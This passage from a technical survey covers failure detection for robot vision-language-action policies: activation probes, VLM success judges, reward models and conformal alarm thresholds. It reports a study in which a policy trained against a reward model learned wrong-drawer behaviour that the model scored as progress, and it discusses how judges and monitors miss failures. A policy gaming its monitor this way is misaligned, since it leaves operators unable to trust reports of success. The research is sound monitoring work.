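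$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma\bigl(g(e_\tau)\bigr),$$

where $e_\tau$ are the features at time $\tau$, $g$ is the network, and $\sigma$ squeezes its output into the range from 0 to 1. If the outputs are 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the score rises from 0.1 to 0.2, 1.0 and 1.9. Training pushes the score up at every moment of a failed run and down at every moment of a successful one.

The other version uses an LSTM, a network that carries a memory from one step to the next:

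$$s_t = \sigma\bigl(\mathrm{LSTM}(e_1,\dots,e_t)\bigr).$$

This score stays between 0 and 1, and it can fall again if the robot recovers. The summed score can only rise.

These are the average ROC-AUC values in simulation, on tasks that were new to the detector:

| Score | ROC-AUC | Action samples per step |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.54–0.62 | 1 |
| Spread of sampled actions | 0.62–0.71 | 10 |
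| STAC | 0.65 | 10 |
| STAC with one sample | 0.74 | 1 |
| Distance to the nearest stored features | 0.70–0.74 | 1 |
| *SAFE*, LSTM version | 0.77 | 1 |
| *SAFE*, summed version | 0.78 | 1 |

The averages don't all cover the same policies. Token scores apply to two of the four combinations of policy and benchmark, and STAC to three. On those three, the *SAFE* detectors average 0.79 and 0.80, so the difference in coverage doesn't explain their lead over STAC. Their lead over the nearest-neighbour distance is much smaller. That distance also uses failed runs, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from having features of both successful and failed runs to compare, and less from the trained network.

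Failures were harder to detect on the real arm. On the three held-out tasks out of 13, the summed version scored 0.64 and the best distance score reached 0.60. Single-sample STAC scored 0.38, so successful runs usually had higher failure scores than failed ones. A robot that replans to correct a poor approach may get a high STAC score, while a frozen robot gets a low one because its plans stay consistent.

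### Finding the failure within the run

Hide-and-Seek, a detector by Park and colleagues, uses the same end-of-run labels as *SAFE* but learns which moments matter through the two-part training described earlier. Park and colleagues compared it with the older detectors on tasks that none of the detectors had trained on. The figures are balanced accuracy in percent.

| Policy and tasks | STAC | *SAFE*, summed | Hide-and-Seek |
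|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 62.4 | 77.5 | 83.4 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 49.0 | 80.1 | 89.2 |
| π0.5, VLABench | 59.1 | 64.1 | 71.3 |
| π0.5, real arm with cubes | not tested | 79.7 | 91.4 |
| π0.5, real arm with kitchen objects | not tested | 87.8 | 97.2 |

Hide-and-Seek did best in every row. But on the cube tasks the detectors had trained on, *SAFE* was slightly ahead, at 99.2% compared with 96.6%. This fits the idea that labelling whole runs lets a detector learn the peculiarities of its training tasks.

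Remembering earlier steps also helped detect failures. On OpenVLA, the LSTM version of Hide-and-Seek had a balanced accuracy of 84%, averaged over familiar and new tasks, compared with 77% for a version that judged each step separately. A single frame of a closed gripper next to a bowl may not show whether the robot is about to grasp it or has just missed.

Park and colleagues also tried a small open VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, as a monitor. It reached 71% and took 2.3 seconds per judgement, while Hide-and-Seek took a millisecond. The test put the VLM at a disadvantage, because judging a single frame as a failure was enough to flag the whole run, and the VLM had no training on this robot's failures.

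The thresholds in these tests were set to allow false alarms in 15% to 25% of successful runs. In the bowl example, that rate would produce roughly 10 to 18 needless requests in the 70 runs that would have succeeded, compared with 7 in the original table. A household would probably want a threshold that gives fewer false alarms, but it would miss more failures.

### Does the robot know that it is failing?

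The case for a general internal sign of failure rests on a plot in *SAFE*, which shows π0-FAST's features from ten simulated tasks, compressed to two dimensions. Features from failed runs gathered in one region, the "failure zone", even when the tasks had different objects and instructions. In one run, the features moved into this zone after the robot dropped a pot. This pattern motivated the idea of training one detector for many tasks.

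However, the zone seems to depend on failures that look alike. In these tests, π0-FAST mostly failed by making unstable movements that carried the arm into odd positions outside the camera's view, so features that recorded only whether the arm was in view would produce the same zone. OpenVLA, which tended to freeze or shake in various positions, had many small clusters instead. On the real arm, where the tasks and failures were more varied, the plot showed no clear separation. A two-dimensional plot can hide structure, though, and the trained detector did find a usable signal in OpenVLA's scattered features.

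Some of the signal may also reflect how hard the task is. In one simulated test with π0-FAST, the *SAFE* detector flagged 40% of the failures after the first timestep, when the robot had barely moved and hadn't yet made a mistake. The features may show that the policy usually handles that scene or instruction badly. That is useful for deciding whether to ask for help, but it isn't evidence that the policy can detect its own failures.

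A robot's features can contain evidence of failure that its policy doesn't act on, so it is too strong to say that the robot knows it is failing. In two of the examples in *SAFE*, the robot missed its grasp and went on to the placing movement anyway, and the failure score rose. The score rose because the features had changed in a way that a separate network could detect, after training on runs that people or a simulator had labelled as failures. The policy had no such training.

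Two experiments would help settle this. Researchers could train an equally small detector on features from an ordinary vision model and the arm's joint positions. If this detector did as well, the VLA's features would contain nothing about failure beyond what the cameras and joints already show. Researchers could also shift the VLA's features towards the failure zone during a good run and see whether the robot pauses or retries. If its behaviour didn't change, the policy would not be using that signal.

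A robot that uses the score to decide when to ask for help needs it to work on failures that look different from those in training. The 0.64 on the real arm means that a failed run scored higher than a successful one in 64% of pairs.

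## Vision-language models that judge success and explain failure

A detector that reads a policy's activations works only with that policy and usually needs labelled failures for training. A vision-language model (VLM) needs only camera images and the instruction, so the same model can check many different robots. Sentinel uses a VLM to catch robots that consistently take the wrong actions.

A VLM can judge whether a task is done, estimate how far it has progressed, or explain what went wrong. If a robot is putting a bowl in a microwave and the bowl catches on the door frame, a judgment of "not done" is enough to keep the robot from closing the door too soon. But the robot needs to know that the bowl is caught on the frame to choose a good second attempt.

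### One check in the kitchen

Suppose the robot has just put the plastic bowl in the microwave, and the planner must decide whether to close the door. The check could follow the design in *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026), which presents an open model for judging robot runs.

The software takes ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera, including the first and last, and adds the final frame from any other camera, such as the one on the wrist. In a 20-second run, the main frames are 2.2 seconds apart. The prompt contains the instruction, "place the plastic bowl in the microwave", and a question about whether the robot has completed it by the end of the video. A dropped bowl, the wrong bowl or an unfinished placement counts as a failure.

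The model doesn't write a sentence in reply. The software reads the scores $z$ that the model gives to the words "true" and "false" and converts them into a probability of success. Leaving out two negligible corrections, the formula is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_{\text{true}}-z_{\text{false}})/0.9}}.$$

Chen fitted the 0.9 on validation runs to make the probabilities more realistic. If "true" scores 1.8 points higher than "false", $p$ is 0.88.

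Designers have to decide what the robot does with that probability. Suppose the planner continues only if it is above 0.95. At 0.88, the robot moves its wrist camera for a better look, and the new images show the bowl's rim resting on the door frame. The probability falls to 0.10. The robot queries the model again to find out what went wrong, the model answers that the bowl is not fully inside, and the robot pushes it in. The next check gives 0.98, so the robot closes the door. If two pushes had failed, it would have asked someone for help.

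### Success detection as question answering

In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) trained Flamingo, a VLM, to answer questions of the form "Did the robot successfully…?" about video clips of eight frames covering about seven seconds. The correct answers came from people who had marked when each task succeeded. An attempt counted as a success if the model answered "no" for the first clip and "yes" for the last, so the robot got no credit for a gear that was already in place at the start.

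On a real robot arm that inserted and removed gears, Flamingo's balanced accuracy was 94% to 96% for insertion and 82% to 87% for removal. Smaller image classifiers, one for each task, scored 97% to 99%. But when Du and colleagues switched to a camera behind the basket, the classifiers' accuracy fell to between 51% and 86%, while Flamingo's stayed between 76% and 91%. Flamingo's pretraining included far more varied images, which probably made it less dependent on one view.

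New tasks were harder. In a simulated house, Flamingo scored 59% on types of tasks that weren't in its training, compared with 50% for chance and about 88% for people. Without any training on the simulated house, it did little better than chance.

### Turning a run into a text

A yes-or-no answer gives the robot little help with its next attempt. *REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) uses a language model to explain failures from a written record of the run. The record has three levels. The lowest lists objects, their relative positions, and sounds. The middle level keeps only the moments when something changed, and the top level describes the scene at the end of each step.

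The language model, GPT-4, first reads the top level of the history and judges whether each step achieved its goal. If a step failed, the model receives the more detailed history and explains why. In one example, the robot tries to put a pot on the stove at second 44, but the pot isn't in its gripper. The history shows that the robot dropped it at second 36. If every step succeeded but the task still failed, the model looks for a mistake in the plan, such as turning on the wrong burner.

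In simulation, human evaluators rated 88% of the explanations as correct and informative when the robot had made a physical error, and 84% when the plan was wrong. When GPT-4 received the record all at once, without the separate steps, the figures were 47% and 61%. On a real robot arm, removing sound lowered the explanation score for physical errors by about 20%, because a microphone can pick up a falling object that the camera misses.

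The simulated tests supplied the correct identity and state of every object, so the language model never had to work from a faulty description. Every run in the dataset failed, so the tests couldn't measure how often the system would report a failure in a successful run.

### Training on manufactured failures

In *AHA*, Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2024) trained a VLM to judge success and explain failure directly from images. Their software, FailGen, creates failures by changing one key position or action in a successful simulated demonstration. It can leave the gripper open, loosen the grip on the way, shift or rotate the hand, skip a rotation, swap two steps, or send the hand to the wrong object. The simulator confirms that the changed run fails, and a template supplies the explanation. This produced about 49,000 image-question pairs from 79 tasks.

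AHA receives a single image with a row for each camera and a column for each key moment. It answers "yes" or "no" to whether the robot succeeded and, if "no", gives a reason, such as the gripper being rotated incorrectly. Across three test datasets, it scored 10.3% higher than GPT-4o did when given worked examples. Three robot systems had success rates averaging 21.4% higher with AHA's feedback than with GPT-4 models.

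Later projects covered a wider range of failures. For *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) perturbed both real and simulated recordings and had VLMs write step-by-step reasoning for each. Their model checks both plans and movements, using several camera views. *RoboFAC* (2025) presents a model that detects a failure, finds the step where it happened, names its type and suggests how to adjust the arm for a retry. *I-FailSense* (2025) pairs unaltered video of a successful run with the wrong instruction, such as "rotate the red block left" when the robot turned it right. This takes almost no extra work and targets failures where the robot confidently acts on the wrong object, which other detectors score as normal.

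### How the judges do on other robots

These models did well in their own tests. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 VLMs on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, most of them with real robots. Three quarters of the failures were natural, not staged or edited. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 77% balanced accuracy.

The models trained to detect robot failures did worse than the general models they started from:

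| Failure detector | Balanced accuracy | Its starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 62.7% | 62.9% |
| RoboReward-8B | 61.9% | 67.5% |
| RoboFAC-7B | 51.4% | 55.5% |
| FailSense, from the *I-FailSense* project | 50.3% | 50.6% |

Guardian did better than its starting model on the two sources from its own project, but on the other 11 it averaged 60%, compared with the starting model's 64%. A model that learns from perturbed demonstrations may learn to recognise the perturbation.

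A simpler explanation for RoboFAC's low score is that it tends to label runs as failures even when they succeed. On a balanced set from its own project, it labeled all 30 failures correctly but also labeled 28 of the 30 successes as failures. Its published accuracy was 80.6% on a test in which 79.7% of the runs had failed, so always answering "failure" would have scored almost as well.

Newer general models don't clearly do better. Chen tested several on two sets of recordings. One set came from the SO-101, a cheap arm that also supplied training runs for RoboJev. The other came from labs and robots that were not in RoboJev's training data. The figures are balanced accuracy.

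| Model | Images of each run | SO-101 | Other labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 10 frames and final side views | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| RoboJev's starting model | 10 frames and final side views | 88.1% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 frames | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 frames | 91.9% | 73.9% |

Unfamiliarity explains only part of the drop in the last column. The recordings from other labs are probably harder to judge, since GPT-6 Astra had no special training on the SO-101 and still fell by 15 points. The general models might have done better with more frames.

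RoboJev's probabilities also became less reliable in the other labs. Its expected calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.15, mostly because it gave success too low a probability. A planner with a cutoff of 0.95 would then repeat many steps that had gone well. Someone installing such a judge in a new kitchen should first test it on labelled runs from that kitchen.

### Progress and reward models

A progress estimate stops rising when the robot gets stuck, so it can show a ten-second stall that a success check at the end of a step can't. *TOPReward* (2026) gets this estimate from an ordinary VLM without further training. It gives the VLM the video so far and uses the probability that the VLM assigns to an answer meaning "complete" as the progress score.

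In a successful demonstration, progress and time rise together, so a model that merely counts frames will seem to estimate progress accurately. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) therefore calls for tests with failures, reversals, pauses and recoveries. Another remedy is to shuffle the frames before the VLM estimates the progress in each one, as Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) describe in *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 ways to check robot behaviour.

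Google has made success and progress checks a central feature of its Gemini Robotics-ER models, which plan a robot's steps and leave the movements to a VLA. In April, Google DeepMind (2026) listed success detection among the main abilities of version 1.6. In July, Hansen and Xu (2026) reported in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the successor to version 1.6 judges success from continuous video, while earlier versions used still images. The change should help the model notice spills and slips during a step.

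In Google's tests, ER 2 assigned video frames to the right fifth of a task 57.4% of the time. Guessing would be right 20% of the time if the fifths were equally common. The model found the frame in which a decisive event happened, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and was off by 0.96 seconds on average. It therefore seems much better at recognising a clear event than at judging whether a task is 50% or 70% complete.

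Researchers also build *reward models*, which score a robot's runs so that a policy can learn from them. The same scores can help monitor the robot for failures. *RoboReward* (2026) had 22 VLMs rate the final progress of a run from 1 to 5. Its own 8-billion-parameter model was off by 0.67 points on average, compared with 0.91 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. Yet when Navasardyan and colleagues asked models to judge whether clips from the same project showed success or failure, RoboReward reached 71% and Gemini 3 Flash 86%. A model with a small average error on a five-point scale can still mistake failure for success, or success for failure.

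An average can also hide a dangerous type of error. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied a robot that had to open the middle one of several drawers. A reward model called Robometer separated successes from failures with a ROC-AUC of 0.85, but most failures made little progress and were easy to recognise. For failures where the robot opened the wrong drawer, the ROC-AUC was only 0.54, close to chance. In another group of runs, Robometer's success test accepted 89% of the wrong-drawer runs and only 73% of the real successes.

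### Where the judgements go wrong

Navasardyan and colleagues informally reviewed the reasoning that one model, Gemma 4, wrote before a small share of its wrong answers. The model often mentioned the key uncertainty but still answered "success". For example, it counted a bolt as inserted after the robot had carried it to the hole and turned it halfway. This suggests that the model answers "success" unless there is proof of failure, whereas a safe check would require proof that the task succeeded. More reasoning didn't seem to help, since the wrong answers came with longer reasoning than the right ones.

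Other models make the opposite error and reject successes. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 classified more than half of one policy's successful runs as failed grasps. Designers therefore have to measure missed failures and wrongly rejected successes separately for the model they use.

Reasoning cannot fix errors caused by hidden objects. In Chen's tests, a person watched 200 videos shared online by robot hobbyists and researchers, and in 65 of them could not tell whether the robot had succeeded. Extra cameras help only if the model combines their views properly. In one *FailBench* example, a bunch of grapes seemed to be in the gripper in one camera's view, but two other cameras showed it still on the table. Gemma 4 received all three views and output "success". Earlier frames also help. When RoboJev received only the final images, its ROC-AUC in the other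 labs fell from 0.89 to 0.78.

Small contact errors are the hardest failures to detect. None of the 13 models in *FailBench* exceeded 60% on a set of assembly tasks, in which a peg might stop just short of its hole. The evidence may cover only a few dozen pixels. Navasardyan and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash mark the relevant region and then judge an enlarged view of it. This raised its average score by 2.3 percentage points and its score on one set of simulated scenes by 11, but lowered its scores on some other sources. Its assembly score rose only from 57% to 59%. A force sensor might show directly whether the peg is seated, and some of the source datasets include force readings, but *FailBench* used only images.

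The wording of the task can also change the verdict. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) showed models the same videos with about nine rewordings of each instruction and counted the videos that received both a clear failure score and a clear success score. When the rewordings only swapped in synonyms, GPT-5.1 gave both scores to 15% of the videos and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 5%. When the rewordings switched between describing the action and describing the goal, the figures rose to 30% and 16%.

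The smaller of the two RoboReward models was steadier, at 3% and 9%, though the videos came from the RoboReward project's own benchmark. A robot can avoid part of the problem by always phrasing the check in the planner's standard wording, whatever words the person used.

### Scoring an explanation

A wrong explanation can sound as convincing as a right one. In another *FailBench* example, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, and the apple never appears again. In a verification step of its reasoning, Gemma 4 described the apple as clearly visible in the bowl. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, models often reported that the gripper had touched and tried to grasp an object when it had touched nothing. Gemini 3.1 made this error in more than half of the cases without contact.

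The simplest way to score explanations is to have the model choose from a fixed list of causes. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* had four VLMs classify why runs by three policies had succeeded or failed. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 did best, averaging 52% accuracy, and the weakest model reached 28%. A fixed list makes scoring objective, but a model can't get credit for a correct cause that isn't on the list.

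Free-form explanations must be compared with a known cause. *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) reports the share of explanations that match the true one. *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (2026) uses a language model to rate how closely each explanation agrees with the true one. Such a rating is easy to get, but it could reward similar wording. "The gripper closed too far left of the bowl" and "the gripper closed too far right of the bowl" share nearly every word, but a retry based on the wrong one will miss again.

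Liu and colleagues also scored explanations in two ways that are harder to satisfy with fluent text. First, they checked whether the model correctly identified when the failure happened, which it did for 96% of physical errors and 81% of planning errors. Second, they had a planner write a correction from the explanation and ran the correction in the simulator. After physical errors, 79% of tasks succeeded with an explanation and 42% without one. The second measure is the most useful for a robot that has to recover by itself, because it shows whether the explanation leads to a better action.

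Even this test can't reveal a cause that the record doesn't show. In Pathak and Krishna's simulations, for example, camera images were a poor guide to why objects slipped. In such cases, a VLM should report that the object slipped and leave the cause open. If it guesses that the surface was slick, the person who gets the help request may start by drying the bowl when the actual problem was its weight.

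### How long a check takes

RoboJev typically answers in 0.26 seconds on one high-end graphics processor, not counting the time to transfer and decode the video. GPT-4o needed 14 seconds in Sentinel. Even in 0.26 seconds, an arm as fast as Podolinsky and colleagues' would execute about two action chunks. RoboJev also takes up about 55 gigabytes, so many robots would have to run it on another computer and wait for the network.

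Like Sentinel's VLM, RoboJev has to wait for visible evidence. Chen trained it on whole attempts and warns that neither a low average error nor high confidence makes it a safety monitor.

VLM checks therefore fit best between steps, when the robot can pause. A faster detector can monitor the movement. Slow checks are most valuable just before an action the robot can't undo, such as starting the microwave.

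### When the judge and the policy make the same mistake

Most VLAs start from a vision-language model, and a developer might use the same model as the judge. If that model mistakes a shiny metal bowl for plastic, the policy may pick up the bowl and the judge may then approve it. Wan and colleagues similarly warn that scores from the policy's own model can be high for a failure that the model doesn't recognise.

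A direct test would take two judges with equal overall accuracy, one built on the same base model as the policy and one built on a different base model, and compare them on the same failed runs. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

Indirect evidence comes from *FailBench*, where Navasardyan and colleagues measured how much the errors of two judges overlap by dividing the number of attempts both got wrong by the number at least one got wrong. The overlap was 40% for the 8-billion and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, while independent errors would have given about 20% at their error rates. For the larger Qwen model and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, the overlap was 34%, compared with about 19% for independent errors.

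Both pairs shared errors nearly twice as often as chance would predict, and belonging to the same family added little. Much of the overlap probably comes from videos that are hard for any model. But these models served only as judges, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when the policy controlling a robot and its judge share a base model.

Adding more judges also helps only a little. A majority vote of the three best models in *FailBench* reached 78%, compared with 76% for the best model alone. On the assembly tasks, the vote reached only 55%. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) cites a finding that a panel of nine language models judging text provided about as much information as two independent votes. A force reading or a camera at another angle would probably add more than another model given the same images.

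Training can make a policy and its monitor share errors even when the two models have nothing in common. Luo and colleagues trained a drawer-opening policy to earn high scores from Robometer. On a real arm, its success rate rose from 10.8% to 17.5%, but the share of runs in which it failed by opening the wrong drawer rose from 8.3% to 24.2%. Training with a simulator's accurate success signal left that share at 10.0%. The policy had learned behaviour that Robometer wrongly scored as progress, so Robometer would miss many of the failures it had helped to produce if it were also used as the monitor. The researchers removed most of the effect in training by editing the images before scoring them, so that every object the instruction didn't mention appeared in its original place.

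### Retrying, moving on or asking

After a check, the planner can move on if the step is clearly done, or retry if it clearly isn't and another attempt is safe. If the view is unclear, the robot should look again first. It should ask for help if it still can't tell, if several retries have failed, or if a retry could cause damage. For example, another attempt may be justified if a bowl has tipped over, unless the bowl is broken.

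A false "not done" wastes time and may undo good work, for example if the robot reaches back into the microwave and knocks over a bowl that was standing properly. A false "done" sends the robot into the next step even though the previous one failed. If the bowl is still on the counter, the robot may close the door correctly, pass the check for that step and then start an empty microwave. The later checks can all be correct about their own steps even though the task has already failed.

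These errors add up over a long task. Imagine five steps, each with a 90% chance of success per attempt. The robot repeats a step until the judge accepts it, and every attempt and judgement is independent. Three judges could all have a balanced accuracy of 77%, like the best model in *FailBench*, and still produce very different results:

| Judge | Accepts a good step | Accepts a failed step | Tasks with a false "done" | Needless retries per task |
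|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 95% | 41% | 21% | 0.3 |
| Even | 77% | 23% | 15% | 1.4 |
| Strict | 59% | 5% | 5% | 3.4 |

Without any check, 41% of the tasks would contain a failed step, so even the lenient judge helps. The real benefit would be smaller, because a judge that can't see the bowl's rim in one attempt probably won't see it in the next. A further check of the whole goal before the microwave starts would catch some of the remaining errors, provided it uses a view the earlier checks didn't have.

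## Setting the alarm threshold

Every failure score needs a threshold, and one that looks strict at each check can be lax over a whole run. Suppose that while a run is going well, the score has a 1% chance of crossing the threshold at any one check. If the robot makes 100 independent checks per run, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63.$$

An arm as fast as the one Podolinsky and colleagues used makes 100 checks in 12 seconds. In the bowl example, it would interrupt about 44 of the 70 runs that would have succeeded.

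Real checks aren't independent, because a score that is high now will probably still be high a tenth of a second later. The chance of at least one false alarm during a run therefore usually lies between 1% and 63%, and the per-check rate alone isn't enough to work it out. An engineer could divide the allowed chance of a false alarm by the number of checks, so a 5% limit over 100 checks would become 0.05% per check. This keeps false alarms within the limit, but if the scores mostly rise and fall together, it sets the threshold far too high and the detector misses failures that a lower threshold would have caught.

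### One threshold for the whole run

It is simpler to treat each run as a single case, as Ren and colleagues did with multi-step plans. The engineer records the highest failure score in each successful calibration run and applies split conformal prediction to these peaks. With 79 successful runs and an acceptable false-alarm rate $\alpha$ of 10%, the threshold is the 72nd smallest peak, since $80\times 0.9=72$. A new successful run then has at most a 10% chance of setting off the alarm, regardless of how many checks it contains or how closely they are related.

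A lower false-alarm target requires a larger calibration set. With 12 successful runs and a 5% target, the same rule would set the threshold at the 13th smallest peak. There are only 12 peaks, so the threshold is infinite and the alarm never sounds. A 5% target needs at least 19 successful runs, and a 1% target needs at least 99. Podolinsky and colleagues had 12 to 14 successful runs per calibration set on their real arm, which ruled out any target below about 7%. As with KnowNo, the guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 79 runs and a 10% target, a given robot's actual false-alarm rate is typically within about 3 percentage points of 10%.

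### A threshold that changes during the run

A constant threshold doesn't account for how far the run has progressed. The summed version of the *SAFE* score can only rise, so a value that is normal at the end of a run may be a bad sign after two seconds. A *functional conformal band* varies the threshold over time, setting it at each moment to the average score of successful runs at that point plus a margin.

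Xu and colleagues, whose FAIL-Detect system uses such a band, split the successful calibration runs into two groups. The first group supplies the average score $\mu_t$ at each time $t$ and a width $w_t$, which can be constant or can grow at moments when ordinary runs differ a lot. For each run $j$ in the second group, they find its largest excess over the average, measured in widths:

$$D_j=\max_t \frac{s^j_t-\mu_t}{w_t}.$$

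They then choose a multiplier $h$ that a share $1-\alpha$ of these excesses stay below. The threshold at time $t$ is $\mu_t+h\,w_t$.

Suppose $h$ is 2. At second 2, while the arm is reaching for the bowl, the average score is 0.10 and the width is 0.05, so the threshold is 0.20. At second 6, during the grasp, the average is 0.30 and the width is 0.10, so the threshold is 0.50. A score of 0.35 sets off the alarm during the reach but not during the grasp.

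The band guarantees that if a new successful run comes from the same source as the calibration runs, its score will stay below the threshold at every moment with probability at least $1-\alpha$. It guarantees nothing about failed runs, because none were used in calibration. Even a score made of random numbers could meet this guarantee. At $\alpha=5\%$, such a score would sound the alarm in about 5% of successful runs and about 5% of failed ones, missing about 95% of the failures. The paper on *SAFE* says that a score outside the band indicates failure with "nominal confidence" $1-\alpha$, which a reader could easily misread as meaning that 95% of alarms are real.

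The band also depends on runs keeping roughly the same pace. If a dim kitchen slows the robot down, the grasp may come at second 9, when the band is set for the lower scores typical of carrying the bowl. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a constant threshold for this reason.

### Bounding false alarms and misses together

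Calibration can support a guarantee about missed failures only if the calibration runs include failures. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a general procedure that can handle several error rates at once, each with its own target. It runs a hypothesis test on each candidate threshold. The test starts from the assumption that at least one error rate exceeds its target, and the procedure accepts the threshold only if the calibration runs make that assumption implausible.

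Podolinsky and colleagues apply this to two targets, a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum early detection rate. Suppose the targets are 20% and 35%, and the calibration set has 80 successful and 100 failed runs. A certain threshold gives false alarms in 6 of the 80. If its true false-alarm rate were 20%, the chance of seeing 6 or fewer would be

$$P\bigl(\mathrm{Bin}(80,\,0.2)\le 6\bigr)\approx 0.0018.$$

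They make the same calculation for the failures that the alarm missed or caught too late, and use the larger of the two probabilities.

Testing many thresholds creates the same problem as making many checks, since a bad one may pass by luck. One solution is to test the thresholds in an order fixed in advance and stop at the first that fails. Very low thresholds cause too many false alarms and very high ones miss too many failures, so the acceptable ones lie in the middle. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore start from 40 points along a grid of 181 thresholds. They allow a 10% chance of accepting any bad threshold, split equally among the starting points, so each gets 0.25%. At that level, the threshold in the example passes only if it causes at most 6 false alarms in the 80 good runs and catches at least 50 of the 100 failures in time.

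With at least 90% probability, every threshold the procedure accepts meets both targets, provided new runs come from the same source as the calibration runs. The engineer can pick any of them, such as the one that caught the most failures early. If the procedure accepts no threshold, the engineer knows before deployment that this detector and calibration set can't support the guarantee.

### VLA-TuG

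Podolinsky and colleagues built their detector, VLA-TuG, with such promises in mind. It is a *probe*, a small network that reads the internal activations of a larger one. Each time the VLA plans, the probe receives 6,144 numbers summarising an intermediate layer's computations from the main camera, the wrist camera and the instruction. An LSTM combines these numbers with earlier inputs, and separate outputs give the failure score and the likely type of failure. The probe is about 0.2% of the VLA's size, trains in 7 seconds and adds about 0.1 milliseconds per step.

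The researchers trained it on the steps before the failure onset, for the reasons given earlier. Their data consist of 3,180 labelled simulated runs by π0.5 and GR00T, plus 399 runs on a real arm. They rebuilt the older detectors on the same data and compared early detection rates, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. These are the averages, in percent, for tasks the detectors had not trained on:

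| Detector | LIBERO-10, π0.5 | LIBERO-10, GR00T | LIBERO-X, new tasks | LIBERO-X, new combinations | LIBERO-X, new skills | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-TuG | 47.9 | 47.4 | 40.2 | 47.0 | 39.0 | 25.8 |
| *SAFE*, LSTM | 34.9 | 51.2 | 40.4 | 41.2 | 30.1 | 25.1 |
| *SAFE*, summed | 39.9 | 39.2 | 42.3 | 46.2 | 23.5 | 20.2 |
| FailureSpot | 36.2 | 44.7 | 20.4 | 26.2 | 19.6 | not tested |
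| Mahalanobis distance | 40.2 | 29.2 | 30.6 | 22.3 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| STAC | 36.4 | 17.5 | 28.0 | 28.7 | 21.5 | not tested |

VLA-TuG came first in four of the six columns. On LIBERO-X, its clearest lead was on new skills, while on new combinations it beat the summed *SAFE* detector by less than a point. On tasks included in the training runs, the Mahalanobis distance beat VLA-TuG in four of the six settings, but it lost most of that accuracy on new tasks.

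These figures need a baseline, because chance is not 50% here. Imagine a detector that ignores the robot and sounds the alarm at the very start of a randomly chosen share $x$ of all runs. Its false-alarm rate is $x$, and so is its early detection rate, since an alarm at the start always comes before the onset. Its average over the range is

$$\frac{1}{0.4}\int_0^{0.4} x\,dx = 0.20.$$

Random alarms would thus score 20%. On new real-robot tasks, VLA-TuG scored 25.8%, only about 6 points better, with a standard deviation of nearly 12 points across test splits. The summed *SAFE* detector and the Mahalanobis distance did about as well as random alarms. A detector that scores near 20% might still have learned to recognise failures reliably, but only after the onset. The real-arm data also included only about 50 runs for each of eight tasks, so more runs might raise the score.

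Predicting the type of failure was similarly hard on new real tasks. VLA-TuG's top prediction was correct 22% of the time, averaged across failure types, compared with 20% for random guessing. On new LIBERO-X tasks, it was correct 26% of the time, against 14% for random guessing. In demonstrations, software used this prediction to nudge the gripper after an alarm before the policy resumed, but the researchers did not measure how often this helped.

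### How the guarantees held up

Podolinsky and colleagues tested the calibration on LIBERO-X with 14 splits of the tasks and runs. For each false-alarm target, they looked for the highest early-detection target that Learn-then-Test could certify in at least half the splits. The last three columns cover only the certified splits.

| Targets: false alarms, early detection | Splits certified | False alarms, seen tasks | False alarms, unseen tasks | False-alarm target held on unseen tasks |
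|---|---|---|---|---|
| at most 15%, at least 15% | 7 of 14 | 5.3% | 9.8% | 86% of splits |
| at most 20%, at least 35% | 7 of 14 | 10.4% | 15.5% | 71% |
| at most 30%, at least 45% | 7 of 14 | 15.2% | 24.5% | 86% |
| at most 40%, at least 55% | 10 of 14 | 24.1% | 43.3% | 60% |
| at most 50%, at least 65% | 10 of 14 | 31.1% | 59.2% | 40% |

On seen tasks, both targets were met in every certified split. The guarantee does not apply to unseen tasks, where the false-alarm target was met in 40% to 86% of the certified splits. At the same targets, a constant threshold calibrated on successful runs met the false-alarm target on unseen tasks in at most 21% of the splits, and a functional band did so in at most 29%.

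The guarantees are modest. For the bowl task, the guarantee in the second row would allow up to 14 needless requests for help in the 70 good runs and require timely alarms in only 11 of the 30 bad ones. With a false-alarm target of 10%, the researchers could not certify any useful early detection rate.

Much of the advantage on unseen tasks comes from conservative thresholds. On seen tasks, the certified thresholds produced only about a third to two thirds of the false alarms they were allowed, which left room for the rate to rise. An engineer could get similar room by giving the simpler method a stricter target. With a 10% target, the constant threshold produced 15.6% false alarms on unseen tasks and caught 35.3% of failures early. With a 20% target, Learn-then-Test produced 15.5% and caught 37.0%, excluding the seven splits it did not certify. The real benefits of Learn-then-Test are that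 it provides a guarantee about missed failures and can withhold certification.

The constant threshold's guarantee covers only the average false-alarm rate over calibration sets, and it held on seen tasks. The average was close to the target or below it every time, for example 19.2% for a target of 20%. But the threshold met its target in only 57% to 71% of the individual splits, which Podolinsky and colleagues describe as a false sense of safety. Someone who installs a single robot would prefer the stronger guarantee, which applies to the calibration set they have.

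### How likely an alarm is to be real

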